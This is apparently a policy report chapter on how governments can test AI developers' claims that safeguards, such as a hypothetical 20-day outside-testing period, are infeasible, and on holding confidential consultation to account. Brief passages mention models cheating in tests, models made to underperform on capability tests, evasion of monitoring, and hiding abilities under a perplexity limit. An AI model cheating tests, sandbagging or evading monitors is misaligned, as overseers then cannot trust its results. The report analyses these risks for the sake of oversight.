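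Supporters expected negotiated rulemaking to save time and prevent lawsuits, because people would rarely sue over a text they had helped to write. Cary Coglianese (1997) tested both expectations in *Assessing Consensus*. At the Environmental Protection Agency, which had used the method most, negotiated rules took nearly three years on average, only slightly less than comparable rules made in the usual way. Opponents challenged six of the agency's 12 negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for its significant rules in general. Coglianese suggested that negotiation creates new disputes over who gets a seat on the committee and what exactly the committee agreed.

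Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped devise the method, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese had counted rules on which the committee never reached full agreement, and had measured their duration in a misleading way. Harter also considered many of the lawsuits minor. Coglianese defended his findings in another article the next year. Neither side could settle the dispute with numbers alone, because the agency had completed so few negotiated rules that moving two or three to another category changes the results.

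*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein, 2000) looked at a different benefit. It used interviews with participants in the agency's negotiated and conventional rulemakings, and found that those in the negotiations were more satisfied and reported learning more. This supports the claim that people accept a text more readily when they have helped to write it. However, participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that a rule is good, since people the agency left off the committee may feel differently about the result.

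None of these studies measured whether negotiation tilted rules towards industry. They are relevant to AI codes because governments often justify small groups by promising speed and cooperation, for which the American record gives only mixed support. Negotiated rulemaking also has two protections that a private workshop lacks. Agencies must consider whether a committee can represent the affected interests in a balanced way, and outsiders see the proposal while they can still object to it. If officials settled the 20-day measure with developers in a workshop, they could provide at least the second protection by publishing the agreed wording for comment before anyone signed.

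## How can a government test a claim that a safeguard is not feasible?

When providers told the EU's drafters that outside evaluation was an immature field, the drafters could not check the claim against the companies' records. Officials face the same problem whether a developer makes such a claim in a written comment, a working group or a private meeting. They can start by asking what the developer means.

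### Five claims in one phrase

A developer that calls the invented 20-day measure "not feasible" may be making any of five claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it could mean for the 20-day measure | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No known method | Nobody can give outsiders enough access without exposing the model to theft | A working example from any developer, or failed attempts by engineers who wanted to succeed |
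| No reliable measurement | Testers would reach contradictory results however long they had | Several teams testing the same model separately |
| Too costly | The staff and computing power would cost more than the testing is worth | Records of the extra spending, and an estimate of the harm avoided |
| Too slow | Four weeks is longer than the release can wait | Dated records of past releases |
| Unlawful to share | Privacy, export or secrecy law forbids giving testers some of the material | The exact legal provision, and the view of the authority that enforces it |

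A government can disprove a claim that a safeguard is not feasible by finding one method that works, but failed attempts cannot fully prove the claim. Feasibility also changes over time. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) defines technical feasibility as the availability of agreed engineering solutions for carrying out a proposal. It gives the example of watermarking, which hides a signal in AI output so that software can recognise it later. In 2024 experts disagreed sharply about whether watermarking could work reliably for text. The organisations that have since signed the EU's code on marking AI-generated content are willing to try, but a mark that disappears when somebody rewrites a paragraph would still be unreliable.

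A claim that a safeguard costs too much combines a fact with a judgment. Officials should get the figure from the company, whose records might show that outside testing costs $4 million, but they should decide for themselves whether that is too much to pay for a lower risk of a cyberattack.

Claims that the law prevents a safeguard are often the quickest to check, because officials can ask the authority responsible for that law. A developer may say it "cannot" share data when the obstacle is a supplier contract that it could renegotiate. Even a real legal ban may cover only some of the data, so testers could work with names removed or on the developer's premises.

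Before they gather evidence, officials should write down why the developer says a safeguard is not feasible. Otherwise they may spend a month showing that the safeguard is affordable, then learn that the developer's objection was legal.

### Why a developer may overstate the difficulty

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker and wants a somewhat different decision. They found that such an adviser reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

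The 20-day measure illustrates why. Suppose a developer needs time to set up secure access before testing starts. Officials know only that this takes between zero and 20 working days, with every length equally likely. They want to allow exactly the time needed, while the developer wants two extra days as a margin.

If officials believed any figure they were given, a developer that needed four days would ask for six. If officials expected this and subtracted two days, the developer would ask for eight, and so on, so no exact figure is believable.

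The developer can still credibly tell officials whether it needs more or less than six days. If it says "less", officials allow three days, the average of zero and six. If it says "more", they allow 13, the average of six and 20. A developer that needs four days would like six, which is closer to three than to 13, so it truthfully says "less". A developer that needs eight would like 10, which is closer to 13, so it truthfully says "more". A developer that needs exactly six would like eight, which is equally far from three and 13.

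If the developer wanted a margin of five days or more, officials would learn nothing even from a rough answer such as "more", because too many developers would give it. A company's advice is therefore more informative when its interests are close to the public's. Giving a precise figure instead of a vague one does not help if nobody can check it.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser can say anything without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it, because others can verify it. Asking for records brings officials closer to the second situation. If a developer could easily prove that it needs 18 days but declines to do so, officials can reasonably suspect that it needs fewer, unless it has a good security reason for refusing.

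Some companies have a reason to understate the difficulty of a safeguard. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) suggests that the chemical company du Pont may have seen the phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs as a chance to gain customers, because it owned patents on promising substitutes. A developer that already has a secure testing system could gain if officials required its rivals to build one. Officials therefore need to know what a company stands to gain before judging whether its figure is more likely to be too high or too low.

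### When exaggeration pays

Suppose complying with the 20-day measure would cost a developer $4 million. If the developer exaggerates the difficulty and officials believe it, they drop the measure and the developer pays nothing. If officials catch the exaggeration, the consequences cost the developer $10 million in all, for example through lost contracts and a damaged reputation.

Let *p* be the chance that officials catch the developer exaggerating. Honesty costs the developer $4 million, while exaggeration costs it an average of *p* × $10 million. Exaggeration therefore costs less if *p* is below 40 per cent.

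Officials can discourage exaggeration by raising either the chance that a developer is caught or the amount it loses if it is. If a developer gains $4 million by exaggerating and would lose $20 million if caught, a chance of discovery just over 20 per cent would deter it. But a developer can refuse to sign a voluntary code even after officials catch it exaggerating, so it may suffer little more than embarrassment. If that embarrassment costs it less than $4 million, the developer still profits from exaggerating even when discovery is certain.

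Several weak checks can together form a strong one. If each check has a 20 per cent chance of exposing an exaggerated claim, and the checks are independent, two checks would expose it 36 per cent of the time. That is not enough to deter the developer, but three checks would expose it about 49 per cent of the time. These figures are wrong if all three checks rely on the same company logs, because one false log could mislead all three.

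Officials should also avoid punishing honest mistakes. A developer might forecast 2,000 hours of work and need only 500. If it expects the same treatment as a company that lied, it will give vague forecasts or none. Keeping a record of the assumptions behind each forecast makes it easier to tell honest mistakes from lies.

### What competitors already do

A government can most easily test the claim by finding out whether another company already uses the safeguard. If one does, a method exists, and the developer has to explain why it would not work for its own models.

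A government can partly test a claim that the 20-day measure is not feasible by checking what competitors already do. Several leading developers let government testers examine models before release, so none of them can credibly say that outside access is impossible. A developer could still argue that private testers are more likely than government testers to leak a model, or that 20 days is longer than it has ever given testers.

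If no company uses a safeguard, it may be impossible, or nobody may have had a reason to pay for it. Officials should be particularly careful about accepting industry practice as the limit of what is feasible when a code is meant to improve that practice.

Companies may also overstate their safeguards. A developer could say it gave outside testers "extensive access" when they had a single afternoon with the model. Before relying on such a statement, officials should ask one of the testers how long the access lasted and what they could do with it.

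### The same questions for every company

Officials can also ask several developers for the same data on the same form. If four report that outside testing took between 300 and 450 staff hours and a fifth reports 2,600, officials can ask the fifth to explain the difference. It may have exaggerated, its model may need unusual security, or it may have counted work it would have done anyway. To avoid that last problem, the form should ask only for the extra hours the safeguard requires.

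Officials should collect the answers directly from each company. If a trade association compiled them, its members could see one another's figures and agree on what to tell the government.

A government can test such a form before using it, as happened with the G7's 2023 voluntary code for AI developers, written under the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 asked the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor which parts of the code companies were following. With help from outside experts, the OECD drafted a questionnaire and tried it out in the summer of 2024.

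Twenty organisations in 10 countries took part in the OECD's pilot. According to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), they included developers of advanced AI, global technology companies, start-ups, research and academic institutions, and specialist AI compliance and auditing firms. The OECD (2025) later said that some of the world's largest developers had been instrumental in the pilot.

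The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) reports that 14 participants wanted repetitive questions combined, 13 wanted more flexible formatting, and 12 wanted clearer instructions. Nine asked for explanations of terms such as "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". Six wanted the questionnaire to fit better with other voluntary schemes, and six wanted to know how the organisers would use and share their answers.

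The requests for definitions matter most for judging feasibility. A company cannot estimate the work of reporting every "significant incident" until it knows whether that means one incident a year or one a day. Without a shared definition, two honest companies could give very different estimates.

After the pilot, the G7 planned to compare the questionnaire with existing schemes, shorten the text and build an online form. The OECD launched the finished version in February 2025. It then ran a second pilot with organisations from seven countries and released version 2.0 in May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), this version is simpler and has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications on them or put them to use. It also covers AI agents.

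The pilots tested whether organisations could fill in a form. Nobody checked whether they could implement the safeguards they described, or independently measured how long the form took. The G7 also decided not to disclose the participants' answers. This encouraged frank criticism, but outsiders could not check whether complaints about the burden were fair.

The finished reports are public, so officials can look in them for safeguards that competitors already have. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analyses 20 organisations' reports on subjects including risk management, content authentication and safety research. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 of the framework when it was launched, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and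 OpenAI. Anthropic and Google, which the OECD had named among the leading developers involved in 2025, were not on that list, though organisations can send reports at any time.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that OECD staff check that every question has an answer and that links work, but do not verify the substance of the answers. An organisation must declare its answers accurate, and the OECD may remove it from the public list if they turn out to be false. Removal from the list is unlikely to be much of a deterrent to a company that wants to avoid $4 million in costs.

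### Paying for a trial

If the companies' records disagree, a government can pay for a trial of the 20-day measure. Developers could then no longer say they had no budget for it, and smaller companies could afford to take part. The contract could also require all participants to keep the same records and let the government publish the main results.

The participants' interests could still bias the test. A developer that opposed the measure could assign too few engineers and be slow to answer the testers' questions. A testing company that hoped for regular work could make the measure look cheaper than it is. Harrington and colleagues review a long record of similarly biased estimates in public projects. In eight American cities, for example, local officials greatly underestimated the costs of new rail lines and overestimated how many passengers would use them. Federal subsidies favoured large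 rail projects, so the officials had a reason to be optimistic.

Somebody with no stake in the result should therefore run the trial and log the hours. The government should also define success beforehand. For the 20-day measure, success might mean no security breach, fewer than 500 extra staff hours for the developer and no more than five days' delay to the release. If officials set these limits after seeing the results, each side could argue for the limits that suited it.

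A first trial will probably cost more than later ones, because the participants have to write contracts and build secure systems that they can use again. Officials should record these one-off costs separately. The companies most likely to volunteer are those that expect to do well, so a successful trial with a large developer may provide little evidence that the safeguard is feasible for a small one.

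### Tests by officials and outside specialists

Government testers can examine some claims themselves. They are particularly useful when a developer says that no reliable measurement exists, because they can run the same test on models from several companies. If two teams independently get similar results, the developer's claim becomes much weaker.

Joint guidance of July 2026 shows that public institutes agree on some of what evaluators can do now. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that models can cheat in tests, so officials have to read the records of what a model did as well as its score.

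A government test that fails to make a safeguard work is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because the testers may have had too little computing power or the developer may have a better tool that it has not shared. Developers also decide whether British testers get access to unreleased models, so the company making a claim may control the evidence needed to check it.

Outside review helps when the evidence is too sensitive to publish. Two or three independent engineers could read a developer's security logs at its offices and tell officials whether the logs support its claim. They would need to see the original records, because the company's summary could leave out evidence against the claim. They would also need to declare past and future employment with developers, since so few people have the right expertise.

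Reviewers may conclude that a safeguard is feasible with a small change. For example, a developer might show that it cannot let testers copy a model's trained parameters, but reviewers might find that testers could do nearly all their work on the company's computers. Officials should therefore ask reviewers whether the original measure is feasible and, if not, what the closest workable version would be.

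### The Seville process

The EU has used most of these checks together for factories and power stations since the late 1990s. Its Industrial Emissions Directive requires large plants to have permits based on the "best available techniques" for limiting pollution. A technique counts as available if an industry could use it under economically and technically viable conditions, taking its costs and advantages into account. It does not have to be in use in the country concerned, so an industry cannot reject it simply because nobody there has tried it.

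A European Commission bureau in Seville runs the process. For each industry, it brings together national officials, companies and environmental groups to agree on what information they need. Plants then complete a standard questionnaire about their emissions and techniques. The bureau drafts a reference document, collects comments and holds a final meeting to settle the conclusions. Participants who disagree can have their views recorded if they supply evidence and a reasoned argument. National governments vote on the conclusions before the Commission adopts them, and existing plants normally have four years to comply.

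Permit authorities can allow a plant weaker limits if its location or technical characteristics would make the costs of meeting the usual limits disproportionate to the environmental benefits. They must publish their reasons. An exception for one plant therefore doesn't lower the standard for the whole industry.

The process has well-known faults. Companies supply most of the data and often keep their costs confidential, so the economic evidence can be weak. Industry can usually send more specialists than environmental groups. The conclusions normally give a range of emission levels, and many permit authorities chose the lenient end until a 2024 revision of the directive required them to set the strictest limits a plant could achieve.

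The process is also slow. The review for large combustion plants began in 2011, and the Commission adopted its conclusions in 2017. Poland challenged them, and in 2021 the EU's General Court annulled them because the Commission had used the wrong voting rules. The Commission then had to adopt them again.

AI developers release several generations of models in that time, so the drafters of an AI code could not copy the timetable. They also could not hide a company's identity among hundreds of plants, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Emissions are also easier to measure than a model's ability to help an attacker. But drafters could borrow the definition of "available", the standard questionnaire, and the rule that anyone who dissents must supply evidence. They could also grant reasoned exceptions to individual companies instead of weakening a measure for everyone.

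### How accurate cost forecasts have been

Officials who suspect exaggeration may be tempted to cut every cost estimate in half. Past regulation gives only limited support for doing so.

In a 1999 study, Harrington and two colleagues compared forecasts of the direct costs of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules with later assessments. The forecasts were too high for 12 rules and too low for six. The journal version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), also supported the conventional view that forecasts of total costs tend to be too high.

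This debate mostly focuses on more dramatic cases. Before the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, industry forecast costs of up to $1,500 a ton. By early 1999, companies could buy permits to emit a ton for about $150. But this compares an early upper estimate with a market price, and people who believe that forecasts are too high chose the example.

The 25 forecasts came from regulators, and Harrington and colleagues considered industry's figures only as a possible influence on them. They thought bias in industry's own estimates was "perhaps to be expected", which is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure it, so the study does not show how much companies exaggerate.

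For AI, the reasons that past forecasts of regulatory costs were wrong are more useful than the average error. Engineers found cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen, some regulators had estimated the highest possible cost instead of the most likely one, and some rules changed after the forecast.

Often, a rule reduced pollution by less than regulators expected, so it cost less but probably did less good. The same could happen with outside testing. If the 20-day measure cost half as much as developers had forecast, the developers might have exaggerated the cost, or the testers might have done only half the planned work. Officials would have to check how much testing was done as well as what it cost.

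Regulators consistently overestimated the cost of each unit of pollution prevented only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits. For the environmental and workplace safety agencies' rules in general, they overestimated unit costs about as often as they underestimated them.

Forecasters can also leave costs out. In its cost estimates for three waste rules, the US Environmental Protection Agency omitted products such as batteries and fluorescent lamps because it was unsure whether the rules would cover them. The rules did cover them, and a later exemption saved an estimated $200 million. A comparable mistake for an AI code would be counting a developer's staff hours but omitting the computing power that testers use.

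Officials should ask developers for both a likely and a maximum cost, and compare these with what companies spend in the first year. Harrington and colleagues note that such follow-up studies are rare because agencies have little incentive to do them and may be embarrassed by the results. A code's drafters could solve part of this problem by setting a date for the comparison in the code.

### Whether the government can do its part

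A developer may be able to carry out a safeguard that officials cannot supervise. Guha and colleagues examined this possibility for four common proposals for regulating AI and found difficulties with all of them. The proposals would require companies to disclose information, register their models, obtain licences or undergo audits.

| Proposal | Technical difficulty | Difficulty for the government | Possible drawback |
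|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some of the information may be impossible to collect | Officials need the expertise to verify it | Ineffective, or too burdensome for some companies |
| Registration | The criteria may not match the risk | Large numbers of models, evasion and coordination between agencies | May undermine independent evaluation |
| Licensing | Standards that suit every use are hard to define | Supervision and enforcement | May protect established companies |
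| Auditing | Uniform and workable tests are hard to find | Auditors must stay independent | Expensive, though effective |

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* says licensing might be infeasible in the short term because it would need a dedicated agency and clear standards, which could take months or years to establish. The US government designed its voluntary framework quickly, but that is weak evidence that officials could license a whole industry as quickly.

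The 20-day measure is closest to auditing, so its feasibility depends partly on the testers. If only three organisations can do the work and five developers plan releases in the same month, the measure may fail even if every developer cooperates. Officials could prevent this by training more testers or limiting the measure to the most capable models, but weakening it for all developers would not increase the number of testers.

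Guha and colleagues also distinguish whether companies can comply with a safeguard from whether compliance would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost. A safeguard that is easy to comply with can still fail the second test. Late in 2026, two leading developers argued publicly about a proposal of this kind.

### The dispute over perplexity

The proposal concerned perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. It reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text from a huge collection of writing. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, then:

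> perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n* )

The number in the outer brackets is the model's loss. A model that always narrowed the next word to eight equally likely options would have a perplexity of 8. Lower figures mean better predictions.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity as a common measure. Under his proposal, they would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's own results, although he acknowledged that competitors would learn from them (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much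 smarter than people AI can get*).

One objection was that developers' perplexity figures are hard to compare. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that scores depend on the text a company uses and on how its software divides words into pieces. This problem may have a practical solution. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of text for testing every company's models.

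The more serious objection is that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that the measure is easy to game and would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

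Some of his strongest evidence came from OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures from the article, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

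The first three models had almost the same loss but very different abilities. A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. Three Anthropic models showed a similar pattern, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If closed models behaved the same way, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that they would, especially if a limit gave developers a new reason to improve later stages of training.

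Larsen and colleagues explained how a company could cheat on a rule that sets a minimum perplexity for its models. Suppose it built a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Anyone would notice this trick, but a company could find subtler ones. Auditors would have to examine its training methods and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to check for hidden abilities. Some cases would still be unclear, since a company might have good reasons to change how it trains its models.

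None of these objections shows that a perplexity limit is infeasible. Developers can already measure perplexity, and two have published their figures. The dispute is about whether a company could obey the limit and still build the kind of model the limit was meant to delay. Larsen and colleagues thought a company could, but favoured the proposal because it would slow development somewhat and give the industry a standard to improve.

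Kaplan suggested three alternatives to a perplexity limit: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also proposed placing outside auditors inside companies. The three alternatives would cover more of what matters, but they would need auditors at least as much as a perplexity limit would, because a developer could also make a model perform badly on a capability test.

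Both companies would have to compete under any limit the industry adopted, so neither was a neutral judge. But officials could learn more from their exchange than from either company alone, because Kaplan tested OpenAI's proposal against OpenAI's own figures and others could check his argument. A government could arrange a similar exchange by asking one developer to examine another's claim of infeasibility. This would work less well for the 20-day measure if every developer wanted a shorter period, since none would then have a reason to expose a rival's exaggeration.

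## Can confidential consultation be held to account?

Most checks of a developer's claim that a measure is infeasible require the developer's own records, which it will usually show to officials only in private. But a private meeting also hides anything else the developer asks for there. Officials therefore need a way to protect secrets while disclosing who changed the code's text.

### What privacy protects and what it hides

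Confidentiality keeps a developer's release dates from rivals and its unfixed weaknesses from attackers. Supporters of private talks also expect companies to be more candid in them. The evidence for this comes mostly from other fields. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration began asking pilots to report mistakes and near misses, but it received few reports because it could also suspend their licences. NASA took over the scheme the next year and removed names from the reports. Pilots and other aviation staff have since sent in more than two million reports.

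*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) examines the committee that sets American interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that the public would eventually read transcripts of their meetings. Newer members then came better prepared and used more data, but they also became more reluctant to depart from the consensus.

Neither case involved a company bargaining over its own rules. A pilot has little to gain by exaggerating a mistake, while a developer might use a private meeting to admit a weakness or to ask for a favour. Wei, Ezell and colleagues noted in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) that many companies that supported AI regulation in public were much less supportive in private. Private meetings may reveal what a company really wants, but they also let it ask for things it would not defend openly.

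Officials could avoid much of the conflict between confidentiality and accountability by treating a developer's evidence separately from its requests. If a developer asked to cut a testing period from 20 working days to 10, for example, officials could publish the request and name the company, because no attacker could use that information. They could describe evidence that may need protection, such as the developer's release dates, in general terms.

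The White House published neither the framework nor the companies' requests. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" after the White House met with developers in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane had looked forward to a "clear, credible, national framework" with defined criteria and timelines. The companies at the meeting can judge whether the framework fits that description, but outsiders can't without seeing the text.

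### How experts thought industry gained influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy specialists from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The table gives the six most common answers and the safeguards that seem most likely to help.

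| Channel | Interviews | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China | Early access and funding for other groups |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners | Meeting logs, written replies |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university laboratories | Conflict-of-interest rules, independent funding |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about training data | Public summaries of confidential evidence |
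| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives | Few, though drafters from varied backgrounds may help |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and events | Independent funding |

The numbers show how many interviews treated a channel as important, but they don't measure how much it changed policy. The list may also have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. They spoke before any of the governments concerned had begun enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, and more than two years before the White House talks.

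Interviewees discussed agenda-setting most often, and only one discussed information overload, the mechanism at the centre of Wagner's theory. Much agenda-setting happens before officials have a draft. One interviewee thought this early stage was potentially the most important, because it determines what a proposal looks like. A log of meetings about the 20-day measure would not show why officials chose to write about testing time rather than, say, liability.

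Later research has added to the list but has not measured effects. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) defined 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles that the researchers gathered through their own discussions, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 they selected from Reuters, so the results depend heavily on which articles are chosen. Two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles before they discussed their differences.

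Birhane and colleagues also count hyping a technology as a mechanism of capture, a much looser test than Carpenter and Moss's. They acknowledge that their results do not show how any of these practices affected regulation. News reports are a particularly poor guide to private meetings, since reporters never hear about many of them.

### Safeguards and their records

Published meeting logs make advocacy visible. Since late 2014, European commissioners and their closest advisers have had to disclose their meetings with lobbyists. These disclosures allowed one person interviewed by Wei and colleagues to report that industry accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior Commission figures held in 2023. But a log usually gives a name and a subject, not what was requested. Another interviewee expected such disclosures to help only slightly, and most interviewees doubted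 that transparency rules would be enough.

A public summary with a confidential annex would fill part of that gap. In EU investigations of unfairly cheap imports, a company that submits confidential figures must normally also supply a summary that lets others understand their substance. If it neither supplies one nor explains why it cannot, investigators may disregard the figures. For the 20-day measure, a developer could state in the summary that outside testing delayed its last two releases by four to eight days, and give the dates in the annex. Testers could then dispute the delay. The rule needs enforcing, however. In 2011 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body faulted the EU's handling of confidential evidence in a case about screws and bolts.

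Conflict-of-interest rules matter most when outsiders advise on a text or write it, as the EU's independent chairs did. The US Food and Drug Administration requires members of its drug advisory committees to disclose their financial ties. In a 2006 study of 221 committee meetings, Peter Lurie and colleagues found that at least one member disclosed a conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings. Excluding members with conflicts would have made the votes somewhat less favourable to the drugs under review, but would not have reversed any majority. Those members may still have swayed their colleagues by arguing before the vote.

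Limits on moving between government and industry are general rules, not specific to one consultation. US law bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave, but lets them advise a new employer behind the scenes. Officials can also favor a future employer while still in government. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

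For AI, Birhane and colleagues found ten reported cases of people with conflicting public and private roles, six of them in the United States. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), from the campaign group Revolving Door Project, calls such hiring another tool for obtaining lax regulation and lucrative contracts. Strict limits on moves between government and industry would have a drawback, though, because governments need people who know how developers work.

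Funding can bring in groups that could not otherwise take part. California's utilities regulator makes companies reimburse groups that contribute substantially to its decisions, and consumer advocates have used the money for decades to contest gas and electricity prices. The groups must pay their own costs first and wait for a ruling, so a charity with two technical staff might need an advance to study the 20-day measure.

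A written reply to comments shows how officials dealt with a request. The UK government's reply on its cyber security code let readers check its reasoning but seldom showed whose comment had led to a change. A further reason for caution is Love's finding, reported by Tran and colleagues, that American agencies often cite a comment without changing the rule. A reply is more useful if it names the commenter and shows the old wording beside the new.

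A fixed review date gives outsiders a second chance to scrutinize a code. The companies that signed the EU's 2018 disinformation code accepted an initial 12-month period, after which the Commission assessed the results. Its assessment, published in September 2020, found that the code was applied unevenly and lacked common definitions, and officials used these findings to prepare the stronger code of 2022. But nearly four years passed between the two codes, which would be too slow for AI.

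### When American advisers must meet in public

The Federal Advisory Committee Act has restricted one-sided private advice to the United States government since 1972. It applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group to obtain advice and at least one member is not a federal employee. According to CREW, Public Citizen and POGO's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a current case under the Act, the main requirements are that the group have a charter, a defined purpose and a fair balance of members, and that it open its meetings and records to the public. Officials may still close a meeting to protect trade secrets or classified material.

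Officials can avoid the Federal Advisory Committee Act by asking companies for separate opinions, because the courts apply the Act to groups that advise collectively. They can also keep a group's formal decisions for themselves. Vice President Dick Cheney's energy policy group consulted energy executives in 2001, and two organisations sued, alleging that the executives had in effect been members. In 2005 a federal appeals court rejected the claim because only officials had a vote or a veto.

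Governments might also be able to keep consultation confidential by hiring a contractor. A lawsuit against the Pentagon concerns Project Meridian, a group that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up in September 2026 to study future warfare, with members including Elon Musk. The plaintiffs say the group has held at least two closed meetings and lacks balance. Scott Amey of the Project On Government Oversight, one of the plaintiffs, accused the Pentagon of presenting the group as "some kind of contractor-like service", according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026).

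Nobody appears to have sued under the Act over the White House's talks on the AI framework, and such a suit would be difficult. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, but press reports do not show that they did so as a group, and the companies at the August meeting were reviewing a finished text. Outsiders would also need records of the talks to prove that the Act applied, and they would normally get those records through the Act itself.

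Winning a lawsuit under the Act might also change little. In 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing had broken the Act, partly because all its members came from law enforcement. The government could still publish the commission's report, with a notice about the violation.

### The lawsuit over the White House framework

Campaigners have instead used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request existing federal records. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August 2026 and sued four government bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch was influencing which models companies could release, and who could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

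The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. The framework is seven pages long, and most of the other records are emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have a model before its release.

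The government's reasons included national security, confidential business information and the privacy of its own deliberations. The White House official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified, which weakens the security argument, though officials may have classified it since. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

Despite its refusal, the government had to list each record, so the public now knows the framework's title, date and length. The list also shows that officials drew the trusted partners from customer lists they had received in confidence.

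Even if Protect Democracy won its lawsuit outright, the main question about influence would remain open. In September it narrowed its request to the framework's text and legal basis, the trusted partners, and the terms of a related clearinghouse, which leaves out developers' comments on the draft. The law also covers only existing records, so it cannot reveal a chief executive's phone request that nobody wrote down. Requiring officials to record every request for a change would help more than a faster lawsuit.

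### A seat for a public-interest group

Records published later cannot help anyone correct a false claim while officials are still deciding whether to believe it. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group access to all the information available to the regulator, a seat at negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. They called this tripartism.

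One argument for involving a third party is that trust between a firm and a regulator helps both but also makes regulatory capture easier. Both can do better by cooperating than by fighting, because the firm fixes problems without a court order and the regulator forgives small lapses. But the regulator may go on forgiving after the firm has stopped fixing problems. A third party that can see this and act on it makes cooperation safer.

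In talks on the 20-day measure, an engineer from a consumer group could sign a confidentiality agreement and read the developer's release logs. If the developer asked for 10 days and she found in the logs that testing had caused almost no delay, she could tell officials before they agreed. A voluntary code creates no duty that her group could enforce in court. The closest substitute for court enforcement would be a right to publish a dissent that revealed no secrets.

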